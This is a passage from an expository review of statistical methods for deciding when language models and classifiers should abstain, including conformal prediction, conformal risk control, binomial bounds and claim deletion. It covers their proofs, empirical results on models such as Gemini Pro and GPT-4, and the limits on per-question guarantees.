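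However, a bad ranking leads to more errors for the same number of answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. One was the highest probability that the network gave to any label. The other measured how little the network's output varied when they switched off random parts of it. When the network answered only for the 60% of photographs with the highest scores, it was wrong on 10% of them with the first score and on more than 20% with the second.

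Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues sample several responses from a language model to the same question and count how many agree. They note that such a score cannot detect a mistake the model makes with complete confidence.

Once the system has a score, the developer needs to choose a threshold. Choosing the lowest one with an acceptable error rate on the calibration set would favor thresholds whose error rate on those questions was low by chance. The methods below correct for that.

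### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, keeps the calibration set separate from the training data because a model tends to do better on questions it was trained on than on new ones.

The method produces a set of candidate answers. It needs a score that is high when an answer fits badly, for example one minus the probability that the model gives to that answer. Call this the misfit. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the procedure is:

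1. For each calibration question, compute the misfit of the correct answer.
2. Sort the 99 misfits from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Call this value q.
3. For a new question, output every candidate answer whose misfit is at most q.

If q is 0.80, the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Canberra 55%, Sydney 35% and Melbourne 10%, the set contains Canberra and Sydney.

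To prove that the set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time, we rank the unknown misfit of the new question's correct answer together with the 99 others, from smallest to largest. If the 100 questions are exchangeable and no misfits are tied, the new one is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions.

- If it is in one of the first 90 positions, at most 89 calibration misfits are smaller. The 90th smallest calibration misfit, q, is therefore larger, and the set contains the correct answer.
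- If it is in one of the last 10 positions, at least 90 calibration misfits are smaller. So q is smaller too, and the set misses the correct answer.

The coverage is therefore 90/100, and ties can only raise it. For n calibration questions and a permitted miss rate of α, the developer takes the misfit in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If this position does not exist, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* sets the threshold to infinity, and the set has to contain every possible answer. This happens, for example, with eight calibration questions and a target of 90%, because the developer would need the ninth of eight misfits. A 90% target needs at least nine calibration questions, and a 99% target at least 99.

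The proof uses only the positions of the misfits, so it holds however bad the model is. If the misfits are random noise, the sets still have 90% coverage, but this is because they contain a large random sample of all possible answers, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* explains.

A system can use a prediction set to decide when to abstain by answering only when the set has exactly one member. It would abstain on the question about Australia, or it could tell the user that the capital is either Canberra or Sydney. An answer can be wrong only if the set misses the correct one, which happens for at most 10% of all questions, so the joint error rate is at most 10%.

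This rule is stricter than necessary. If a set contains two wrong answers, the system abstains and misleads nobody, but the set still counts toward the permitted 10% of misses. The procedure also needs a list of candidate answers, which open-ended questions don't have. A developer can avoid both problems by directly calibrating the decision whether to answer.

### Conformal risk control for the joint error rate

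*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument from missed answers to other kinds of loss. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied it to abstention by giving each question a loss of 1 if the system answers it wrongly and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the joint error rate.

Suppose that the system answers only if its confidence is above a threshold λ, and let W(λ) be the number of calibration questions that it would answer wrongly at that threshold. The developer chooses the lowest λ for which

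> (W(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the system answers the new question wrongly. With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, W + 1 can be at most 50, so the system may answer at most 49 calibration questions wrongly. The developer lists the model's wrong answers from most to least confident and uses the confidence of the 50th as the threshold.

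The proof compares this threshold with one that nobody could calculate in advance:

1. Add the new question and its correct answer to the calibration set, which makes 1,000 questions. Find the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most 50 of them wrongly. Reordering the questions does not change this threshold, so under exchangeability the new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. The chance that it is one of the 50 is at most 5%.
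2. At the developer's actual threshold, the system answers at most 49 of the 999 calibration questions wrongly. Even if it also gets the new one wrong, that makes at most 50 of the 1,000. The actual threshold is therefore at least as high as the hypothetical one.
3. Raising a threshold can turn wrong answers into abstentions, but it never creates new wrong answers. The chance of a wrong answer at the actual threshold is therefore also at most 5%.

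Step 3 depends on the method's main condition, monotonicity: no question's loss may rise when the threshold rises.

Split conformal prediction is a special case of this method in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the cutoff is the 90th smallest of 99 misfits, nine lie above it, and the limit on the error rate is (9 + 1)/100, or 10%. The method also handles losses between 0 and 1. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of a tumor's pixels that a program failed to mark. Across 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%.

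The limit is rarely much stricter than necessary. If there are no ties and the model errs often enough for the limit to matter, the true average loss is at most 2/(n + 1) below the target, or 0.2 percentage points for n = 999 questions.

A joint limit alone does not make a system's answers reliable, since a system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong still meets a 5% joint limit. A joint limit implies a selective limit only when combined with a minimum answer rate. For example, if a system has a joint error rate of at most 3% and answers at least 60% of questions, its selective error rate is at most 5%.

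### Why the same method fails for the selective error rate

Conformal risk control can't simply use the selective error rate instead, because that rate can rise with the threshold. Suppose a system answers ten calibration questions and gets one wrong, the one it is most confident about. Raising the threshold removes the right answers first, so the selective error rate climbs from 10% to 100%.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) expresses the problem by assigning a loss to each question. The losses in the right-hand column average at most α exactly when the selective error rate is at most α.

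| Outcome | Loss for a joint limit | Loss for a selective limit α |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention | 0 | α |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 1 |

The cautious system described earlier gave 570 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and abstained 400 times. With α at 5%, its total selective loss is 30 + 400 × 0.05 = 50, an average of 5% over the 1,000 questions. Its selective error rate, 30/600, is also 5%.

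Raising the threshold can turn a correct answer (loss 0) into an abstention (loss α). This violates monotonicity, and without monotonicity the original method can exceed its limit by almost any amount for some losses.

A standard repair, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) calls loss monotonization, replaces each loss with the largest loss the same question would have at any higher threshold. This restores the guarantee but is useless here because the system then always abstains. Every right answer would become an abstention at some higher threshold, so its loss rises from 0 to α. The average loss is then at least α even before the method adds its allowance for the new question, so no threshold that permits answers can pass.

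### Binomial bounds for the selective error rate

Another approach uses only the questions the system answers. Suppose a developer fixes a threshold before seeing any results, and the system then answers 600 calibration questions. If the questions are independent draws from one source, the number of wrong answers behaves like the number of heads in 600 tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is the true selective error rate. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each count.

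Suppose the limit is 5%. A system with a true selective error rate of 5% would give 22 or fewer wrong answers about 7.5% of the time, and 23 or fewer about 10.9% of the time. A system with a higher error rate would stay within these counts less often. If the developer accepts the threshold only when there are at most 22 wrong answers, a threshold that violates the limit has at most a 10% chance of passing.

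The same calculation can give an upper bound on the error rate. If 30 of the 600 answers are wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the developer can say with 90% confidence only that the true rate is at most about 6.3%. Even after 100 right answers and no wrong ones, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3%.

Developers usually want to try many thresholds and keep the one with the highest answer rate. Each bad threshold then has a chance of passing by luck. If 20 bad thresholds each had an independent 10% chance, at least one would pass 88% of the time. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted 10% by the number of thresholds, which leaves 0.5% for each of the 20. It works even though the tests share many questions and so are not independent.

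Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to reduce the number of tests. They test a threshold in the middle of the range, continue in the lower half if it passes and in the upper half if it fails, and repeat. For m calibration questions, this takes about log₂ m steps, or 10 for 1,000 questions. They divide the permitted probability by the number of steps.

The proof treats the thresholds as fixed in advance, although the search chooses each one using the earlier results. The argument still works if the true selective error rate never rises with the threshold, because a bad threshold can then pass only if every earlier test was correct, and those correct results determine a single sequence of thresholds. If the true rate can rise, the proof has a gap.

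*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a method without this gap, called fixed sequence testing. The developer puts the thresholds in order before looking at the results, usually from strictest to loosest, and tests each one at the full 10%. The procedure stops at the first failure, and the developer can use any threshold that has passed. No correction for testing several thresholds is needed, because a bad threshold can be approved only if the earliest bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

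The table shows how many of 600 answers can be wrong for each method to guarantee, with 90% confidence, an error rate of at most 5%. Without a margin for chance, the number would be 30.

| Choice of threshold | Permitted chance of a false pass per threshold | Wrong answers permitted |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, fixed in advance | 10% | 22 |
| Fixed sequence, if all stricter thresholds pass | 10% | 22 |
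| Binary search with 10 steps | 1% | 17 |
| Any of 20 thresholds | 0.5% | 16 |
| Any of 1,001 thresholds | 0.01% | 11 |

The last row uses the number of thresholds that *Learn then Test* tries on ImageNet. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that fixed sequence testing greatly improves on the Bonferroni correction there. However, fixed sequence testing ends the search at an early failure, and a very strict threshold may fail because it leaves too few answers to prove anything. With a 5% limit and 90% confidence, even a threshold with no wrong answers needs at least 45 right ones to pass. The developer should therefore start the list at a threshold that leaves enough answers.

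The choice of bound also affects how many wrong answers are allowed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou offer a choice between the exact binomial bound and a simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate, where δ is the permitted chance of a false pass and n is the number of answers. For 600 answers and a single threshold, Hoeffding's inequality allows only three wrong answers, compared with 22 under the exact bound.

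Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, using the Bonferroni correction. However, their printed algorithm tries every confidence score in the calibration set as a threshold and omits the correction, so a developer who copied it would not get the theorem's guarantee. If no threshold passes, their method reports that the requested limit is unattainable, which is more informative than silently abstaining on everything.

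A system with a selective guarantee can still answer often if its confidence scores are good. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, using about 5,000 images for calibration and another 5,000 for testing. Their network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to answer every time. The table gives results for three limits on the error rate, each guaranteed with 99.9% confidence.

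| Limit on selective error rate | Selective error rate in the test | Answer rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96% |

On ImageNet, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% with the same confidence, with the network answering for almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. Language models are harder to calibrate because someone must first decide whether a free-form answer is right.

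### The luck of the calibration set

Conformal risk control and the binomial bounds also give different kinds of guarantee. Suppose 1,000 developers use the same model, but each draws their own 999 calibration questions and applies conformal risk control with a joint limit of 5%. If each system then receives one new question, the guarantee is that on average at most 50 of the 1,000 systems will answer wrongly. Some systems may still have a true error rate above 5%.

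Nearly half of the developers will have a system with a true error rate above 5%, and about 80 will have one above 6%. These figures assume independent questions, scores without ties, and a model that is wrong far more than 5% of the time. If a developer's calibration set happened to contain unusually few confident errors, the threshold will be too low for every future user of that system.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the exact distribution of coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer, across random calibration sets. With 99 calibration questions and a 90% target, coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Coverage falls below 90% for 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for 6%. Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many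 calibration questions.

A high-probability guarantee limits the share of unlucky developers instead. For example, it might ensure that at least 900 of the 1,000 developers get a true error rate of at most 5%. The binomial bounds give this kind of guarantee. A developer can get the same guarantee for the joint error rate by making the threshold stricter, so that the system answers at most 40 of the 999 calibration questions wrongly instead of 49. Trying many thresholds requires no correction here, because raising the threshold never raises the joint error rate.

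A bound on the average error rate across calibration sets is a poor substitute for one that holds for the particular set used. If the true error rate averages at most 5%, Markov's inequality implies only that it reaches 50% for at most one set in ten. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call this result rather weak and describe several stronger ones.

The stronger guarantee also needs a stronger assumption. Suppose a coin toss decides whether all the questions, including the new one, come from an easy exam or a hard one. The questions are exchangeable, so the average guarantee holds. But if the coin selects the easy exam, the calibration set, however large, contains no questions from the hard one, so the developer can't estimate the error rate over both exams. To exclude such cases, high-probability guarantees usually assume that questions are drawn independently from a single fixed source. Dong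 and Shinnou state their theorem for exchangeable questions, but their proof uses independence.

Angelopoulos shows that an average guarantee is also possible for the selective error rate if the choice of threshold is stable. The choice is stable if removing any one calibration question and choosing the threshold again barely moves it in the confidence ranking. No single question then has much influence, and the average selective error rate exceeds α by at most a small amount β. For α = 10% and 1,000 calibration questions, β is about half a percentage point if the largest movement from removing any one question averages three places.

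Angelopoulos states that the selective error rate then exceeds its limit by at most β, but β should be divided by the answer rate, because the loss is averaged over all questions and the selective error rate only over answered ones. If β is 0.6 percentage points and the system answers 10% of questions, the selective error rate could be 6 percentage points above the limit. Lowering the target for the average loss by β avoids the problem.

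In an ImageNet experiment with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy on answered images, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.6 percentage points by repeatedly resampling the calibration set. Accuracy was just below 90% without a correction and slightly above it with one. *Learn then Test* was much more conservative and its results varied more, because it guarantees more than an average. Angelopoulos leaves open how to prove that such estimates of β are reliable.

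### Why the diagonal proofs still hold

These guarantees hold for any model, so they apply even in a world constructed to make the model wrong. Suppose a model is wrong about every question its users ask. The calibration set contains correct answers from that same world, so it reveals the model's errors. Except with the small probability it permits, a method that limits the selective error rate will find no acceptable threshold, and the system will abstain on every question. Xu and colleagues count each abstention as a failure, so their theorem also holds for this system.

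The diagonal argument does not contradict the statistical guarantee, which applies to a world fixed before the questions are drawn. One could fix the whole system, including its threshold, and apply the diagonal argument again to construct another world in which the answers it still gives are wrong. But a developer in that world would have a different calibration set and would choose a different threshold.

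The guarantees also always allow an error rate above zero. Even if the system makes no errors on the n calibration questions, conformal risk control permits answers only when the joint limit α is at least 1/(n + 1). With 999 questions, that minimum is 0.1%. More questions can lower it, but never to zero.

A bad model has to answer fewer questions to meet the guarantee. The table shows this for models whose confidence scores are random noise, with large calibration sets and an error limit of 5%.

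| Error rate when forced to answer | Answer rate under a joint limit | Selective error rate under a joint limit | Answer rate under a selective limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| 100% | 5% | 100% | 0% |

Under a joint limit, even the model that is always wrong answers 5% of questions. Under a selective limit, a model with useless scores answers either everything or nothing, because no threshold makes its answers more reliable. The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on 6.5% of images when forced to answer. Under a 1% limit, it could not have answered anything with random scores, but it could answer 79% of images with its actual scores.

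## What have these guarantees delivered on language models?

The CIFAR-10 network chose one of ten labels, so checking its answers was easy. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, and it can mix true and false statements in one paragraph. Applying the guarantees to language models therefore required confidence scores that work for text and a way to decide which calibration answers were right.

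### Abstaining when sampled answers disagree

In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested conformal risk control on Google's Gemini Pro. They took the model's most likely answer to each question as its main answer, sampled ten more with some randomness, and compared three confidence scores. The match count is the number of samples that agree with the main answer, as judged by the model itself. The expected match count needs less computation, with the model processing all ten samples at once. It is the average of the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives each. The log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the exact wording of its main answer.

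The questions came from two sets. Temporal Sequences contains puzzles, such as using reports of where people saw Jennifer that day to work out when she could have gone to the library. TriviaQA contains trivia questions with short answers. The table gives results for the largest calibration sets, of 3,200 and 800 questions. The last column is the joint error rate divided by the answer rate.

| Questions and joint limit | Score | Answer rate | Joint error rate | Selective error rate |
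|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 67% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 39% | 3.8% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 35% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 46% | 6.2% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 0% | undefined |

Every system in the table met its error limit, but the answer rates differ widely. At a fixed limit, a given model's answer rate depends on how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. If many wrong answers score high, the threshold has to rise until few enough of them remain above it, and the system abstains on every right answer that falls below the new threshold.

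On Temporal Sequences, ranking answers by expected match count clearly worked better than ranking them by log-probability. Gemini Pro often explained its reasoning at length, and each additional word lowers an answer's log-probability, whether or not the answer is right. Agreement between samples does not depend on length in this way.

On TriviaQA, the same score was almost useless. Gemini Pro was wrong on about 20% of the questions when it answered nearly all of them. With the expected match count and a 10% limit, it answered only 35% of the questions, and about 20% of those answers were still wrong. Refusing questions at random would have worked as well. The test set had only 200 questions, so the true error rate on those answers could be several points lower, but there is no sign that the score separated right answers from wrong ones.

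The match count did even worse on TriviaQA because it can only be a whole number from 0 to 10. Even when all ten samples had to agree, too many wrong answers remained, and the only stricter rule was to refuse every question.

The system also abstained on everything when it had only 10 or 15 calibration questions and a 5% error limit, as the formula for conformal risk control requires. Leaving out the formula's allowance for the new question let the system answer, but its joint error rate averaged 7.9% with 10 calibration questions.

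Gemini Pro is long out of date, so these answer rates are weak evidence about current models, but the comparison between scores is more likely to hold for newer ones.

### Deleting doubtful claims from long answers

Withholding a whole biography because of one wrong date also withholds the parts that are correct. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed deleting only the doubtful parts. In this system, GPT-4 answers a question, splits the answer into claims, and scores each one. The system then removes the claims that score below a threshold and merges the rest into a new answer. The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least, say, 80%, the shortened answer contains no false claims.

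The calibration works like split conformal prediction. For each calibration answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. The developer then sets the final threshold high enough to do this for 80% of the calibration answers, plus the usual small margin.

The best practical score was the frequency score, which counts how many of five newly sampled answers contain the same claim. Mohri and Hashimoto tested it on 50 questions from each of three collections:

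- **Biographies.** Only 25–30% of GPT-4's answers were free of false claims. Raising this to 80% meant removing about half of the claims.
- **Google search queries.** The share of answers without a false claim rose from 78% to 93% after the removal of about a quarter of the claims.
- **Mathematics problems.** Removing about 10% of the steps raised the share by about 15 points from roughly 75%.

The method cut the date of birth and award nominations from a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, but kept his profession, his newspaper and his teaching. Most of the shortened biographies lost about half of their claims, so the method did more than refuse the hard cases. But with only 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of error-free answers varied by about 9 points from one random split to another.

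Later work focused on keeping more of the text. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, argued that existing methods removed too many claims to be useful. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on medical questions, allowing at most 10% of answers to contain an unsupported claim. The frequency score kept 24% of the claims on average. A weighted combination of four scores, with weights chosen to keep as many claims as possible, raised this to 39%.

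This still removed most of the text, so they also let the guarantee vary from answer to answer. Their system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports the probability, usually between 50% and 85%, that the remaining text has no unsupported claims. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee with the frequency score required deleting nearly the whole answer. With the better score and a 63% guarantee, almost all of it remained, but about 37% of answers with that guarantee will contain at least one unsupported claim.

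In mathematics, deleting one step can leave later steps without support. In a proof that √2 is irrational, the step "p² is even" makes sense only if the proof still contains "p² = 2q²". A 2025 method called Coherent Factuality therefore keeps a step only if it also keeps every step that step depends on. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, kept this rule but replaced the method's frequency score with one that combines up to 30 features of each step, such as its position and its links to other steps. They learned the weights by simulating the whole calibration procedure during training.

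One test of this used GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 competition problems, with an average of 7.3 steps per solution. With a 5% limit on the share of solutions that contain an error, the average number of steps kept rose from 1.4 to 2.3. With a 10% limit, it rose from 3.3 to 6.0, but the error rate was 10.4%, slightly above the limit. On FELM's 710 simpler problems, the gains were small, and at limits between 6% and 8%, using the frequency score kept more.

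Two cases show what the frequency score gets wrong. One solution used a correct but unusual technique, which the model rarely used when it solved the problem again. The frequency score rejected all 12 of the solution's correct steps, while the learned score kept 9. In the other case, the model repeated a false claim from a meaningless solution in all five new samples. The frequency score kept all seven of that solution's claims, while the learned score rejected them all.

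### Limiting the error rate among given answers

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, published in July 2026, Dong and Shinnou tested their selective limit on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They scored confidence with semantic entropy, sampling ten answers, grouping them by meaning, and measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. A run failed if no threshold could meet the limit.

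The table shows six of the models on TriviaQA with a 5% limit and the exact binomial bound. Answer rates and selective error rates are averages over the successful runs.

| Model | Error rate when forced to answer | Answer rate | Selective error rate | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 4.2% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 57% | 3.7% | 0 |
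| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39% | 3.7% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 24% | 3.8% | 34 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 30% | 5.7% | 99 |

Accuracy alone does not explain the answer rates. Llama 3.1 8B and Vicuna 13B make almost the same number of errors when forced to answer, but Llama can answer 72% of the questions within the limit and Vicuna only 57%. Llama also answers more questions than Qwen2.5 14B, the most accurate of the six models. Semantic entropy evidently ranks Llama's answers better than those of the other two models.

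When the limit is relaxed to 10%, Llama answers 94% of the questions, and even Qwen2.5 3B answers 52% with no failed runs. With the looser Hoeffding bound and a 5% limit, six of the seven models fail in all 100 runs.

The second test, CommonsenseQA, uses multiple-choice questions and was harder for these models. At a 10% limit, Qwen2.5 14B answered 87% of the questions. Vicuna 13B, which gets 35% wrong when forced to answer, answered only 13%.

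These figures come from the printed algorithm, which does not correct for trying many thresholds. Dong and Shinnou justify this by citing fixed sequence testing, but that method requires stopping at the first failure, and their algorithm does not stop there. Still, nearly all the average error rates were within the limits.

### Who decides which answers are right?

All these methods treat the calibration labels as correct. If some labels are wrong, the guarantee limits how often the system gives answers the labeler would reject, not how often it gives wrong answers.

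Labeling multiple-choice answers only requires comparing the chosen option with the right one. For free-form answers, the simplest method is to measure word overlap with a reference answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues accepted an answer if it contained at least half of the reference's words. When they checked 100 answers from each dataset by hand, this rule had mislabeled none from TriviaQA but 13 from Temporal Sequences. A common alternative that also penalizes extra words mislabeled 45 of the Temporal Sequences answers. They therefore had Gemini Pro rate each answer's similarity to the reference from 0 to 10 and counted 7 or more as a match, which produced four mistakes.

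The guarantee is in danger when a judge passes wrong answers. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 80 are wrong, and the judge passes 40% of the wrong ones. It then records only 48 errors. The system appears to have a selective error rate of 4.8%, within a 5% limit, but the true rate is 8%. In general, if a judge passes a share b of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one, then

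> true error rate = recorded error rate / (1 − b).

More calibration questions do not help, because the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on them. A judge that rejects right answers is safe, but it can make the error limit impossible to meet. If it rejects 6% of right answers, the measured error rate will be 6% even for a perfect model, so no threshold could be expected to meet a 5% limit.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that the true joint error rate is at most the recorded rate plus the rate at which the judge passes wrong answers. Four such mistakes in 100 checked answers add (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 5 percentage points, so their 5% limit on Temporal Sequences is only a 10% limit on true errors. The recorded error rate was only about 12% when the model answered nearly every question, so the formal guarantee adds little.

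Dong and Shinnou make no such allowance. On TriviaQA, they count an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.6, a threshold they take from earlier work. Qwen2.5 3B was wrong on 16% of the questions by this standard when forced to answer. Gemini Pro, a much larger model, was wrong on about 20% by the word-overlap rule that made no mistakes in the hand check. The two papers used different samples of questions and different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the similarity rule accepts many wrong answers. If it accepted half of them, Llama's true selective error rate would be about 8%, not 4.2%.

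Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo both to write the medical answers and to judge whether a reference answer supported each claim in them. Some of the references were also written by language models. Their guarantee is therefore about claims that GPT-3.5-Turbo labels as unsupported, but a reader could easily mistake it for a guarantee about medical facts.

Human labels can also be unreliable. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies, so they checked all 150 answers themselves using Google. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as incorrect, and a different choice would have changed the threshold. Careful labeling also limits the size of the calibration set. Cherian and colleagues wanted to test 8,516 biographies and used an automatic judge because human labels would have cost too much.

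### Guarantees met by saying almost nothing

Deleting every claim meets any limit, just as always abstaining does. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the threshold may be so high that the output is uninformative or empty. When Hittesdorf and colleagues set limits of 1% and 2% on the competition problems, their method rejected every step. Only about 19% of the solutions contained an error, which left too few examples to set such a strict threshold.

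Cherian and colleagues encountered a milder form of the problem with short biographies, where their scores were only weakly related to whether claims were true. To keep most of the text and still guarantee success with a meaningful probability, they had to redefine success as at most three false claims per biography.

Partly empty guarantees are harder to notice. One test is to compare a method with a system that ignores the scores and refuses whole answers at random. If 19% of complete solutions contain an error, this system can show about 53% of them and stay within a 10% limit. The table shows this comparison for the claim-deletion experiments, assuming that answers with errors are about as long as the others.

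| Questions | Limit on answers with an error | Claims kept by random refusal | Claims kept with frequency score | Claims kept with learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-4 | 20% | about 28% | about 50% | not tested |
| Competition problems, GPT-5-mini | 5% | 27% | 20% | 32% |
| Competition problems, GPT-5-mini | 10% | 53% | 46% | 82% |
| FELM | 5% | 13% | 42% | 46% |
| FELM | 10% | 27% | 69% | 71% |

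On the competition problems, the frequency score kept fewer steps than random refusal would have. False steps that the model consistently repeats raise the threshold, and the rule about dependent steps then removes more steps. On FELM, the same score with the same guarantee kept about three times as many claims as random refusal. The error rates were almost identical in the two cases, so a developer could not have told from them alone which system was useful.

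Even the share of claims kept can overstate how useful a system is, because it gives every claim equal weight. The statement that Michael Valpy is a journalist counts as much as his date of birth, although a reader who looked him up probably knew his profession already.

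## What does an average guarantee leave unprotected?

An error limit gives every question equal weight, so a system can meet it while failing one group every time. Suppose 10,000 people each ask a system one question, and it answers 9,500 questions correctly. The other 500 come from people who write in a dialect that the model misreads, and all their answers are wrong. The model is equally confident in both cases, so the system never abstains. Its joint and selective error rates are both 5%, so it meets a 5% limit on either.

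In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients on average but could be wrong for every patient under 25. A patient would prefer a guarantee that applies to people who share their age, history and symptoms.

### A guarantee for each question

The strongest such guarantee would hold for every question x separately:

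> For every source of questions and every question x, the prediction set for x contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α.

Vovk proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that no informative method can guarantee its error rate for every individual case without assumptions about the data, and Lei and Wasserman gave another proof in 2014. If the answer is a number, such as the change in a patient's blood pressure, a method with this guarantee must produce prediction intervals that are infinitely long on average.

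A useless method can satisfy the guarantee by ignoring the question, returning every possible answer with probability 1 − α, and otherwise returning none. The theorem implies that no method can do better on a question that has zero probability of appearing in the calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out that a method that is valid for every source of questions must be uninformative for all of them, so it cannot give short lists even when the data are well behaved.

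The proof relies on the fact that a finite sample cannot show which answer is correct for an unseen question. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, and let y be any answer, however absurd, to an unseen question x. A second world could be the same except that one question in ten million is x, with y as its correct answer. In that world, the set for x must contain y at least 95% of the time. But 1,000 questions from that world have at most a one in 10,000 chance of including x. Without x, they look just like questions from the first world, so the method must include y at least 94.99% of the time there too. Making x even rarer brings this figure as close to 95% as we like. Since y could be any answer, each answer must be in the set about 95% of the time.

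Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the result from a classical limit on statistical tests, which Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam. They treat a prediction set as the list of answers that a test fails to reject. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers and zero probability of appearing in the calibration set, and the test may reject the correct answer at most 5% of the time. If the correct answer were instead drawn at random from the 200, the calibration data would be no different, so the test could not detect the change. It can therefore reject a randomly drawn answer at most 5% of the time, so the set contains at least 190 of the 200 answers on average.

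Similar reasoning applies to a system that either gives one answer or abstains. Suppose an unseen question has K possible answers, and the system must keep its joint error rate on that question at or below α. Any of the K answers could be the correct one without changing the calibration data, so for each of them, the system can give a different answer with probability at most α. Adding up these K limits shows that

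> probability of answering ≤ α × K / (K − 1).

With α = 5%, the system can answer an unseen yes-or-no question at most 10% of the time, and a question with many possible answers only about 5% of the time. Under a selective limit below 50%, it can never answer an unseen question.

This limits what a developer can guarantee without assumptions. The model may still have learned the right answer in training, but the guarantee must also hold if the training data was misleading about this one question.

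### What the theorem means for text

Mathematicians call an input with a positive probability an **atom**, and the theorem applies only to inputs that are not atoms. A patient's exact weight, with unlimited decimal places, is not an atom, because no two patients share it. But there are only countably many text strings, so almost every question that users ask has a positive probability, however small. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore does not apply to text.

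In practice this exception helps only with common questions. If a question has probability p, the chance that it appears among n calibration questions is at most np, and the argument above still holds with α replaced by α + np. For a question that one user in ten million asks, with 1,000 calibration questions and α = 5%, α + np is only 5.01%.

A developer can set a separate threshold for each question that recurs often. With a 5% limit, each threshold requires at least 19 calibration examples of the same question, and the system must abstain on any question with fewer. The system then resembles the memorizing model of Suzuki and colleagues, which could answer only questions it had already seen.

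The diagonal proof of Xu and colleagues uses the same weakness, since it changes the correct answer to a question that the training examples leave open. But it covers only computable models and does not say how likely an error is, whereas the statistical theorem also covers methods that no program could carry out and limits how often a system can answer each unseen question. (The proofs based on the halting problem are different, because there the system has the whole program in front of it and may lack only the time to run it.)

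A system can avoid both problems by abstaining on unfamiliar questions, but how often it answers then depends on what counts as familiar. If only exact repetitions count, the system will refuse most of what people ask. To answer more, it has to treat different questions as similar. Unless the developer makes further assumptions, any guarantee will then hold only on average across the similar questions.

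### Groups named in advance

The developer can divide questions into groups, for instance by language or medical specialty, before looking at the calibration data, and then calibrate a separate threshold for each group. If all the questions are exchangeable, those within a group are exchangeable too, so the usual proof works for each group.

Each group then needs its own calibration questions. The table assumes a 5% joint limit, independent questions, scores without ties and a model that errs often enough for the limit to matter.

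| Calibration questions in the group | Standard deviation of the group's true error rate | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 14% |
| 99 | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | close to zero |

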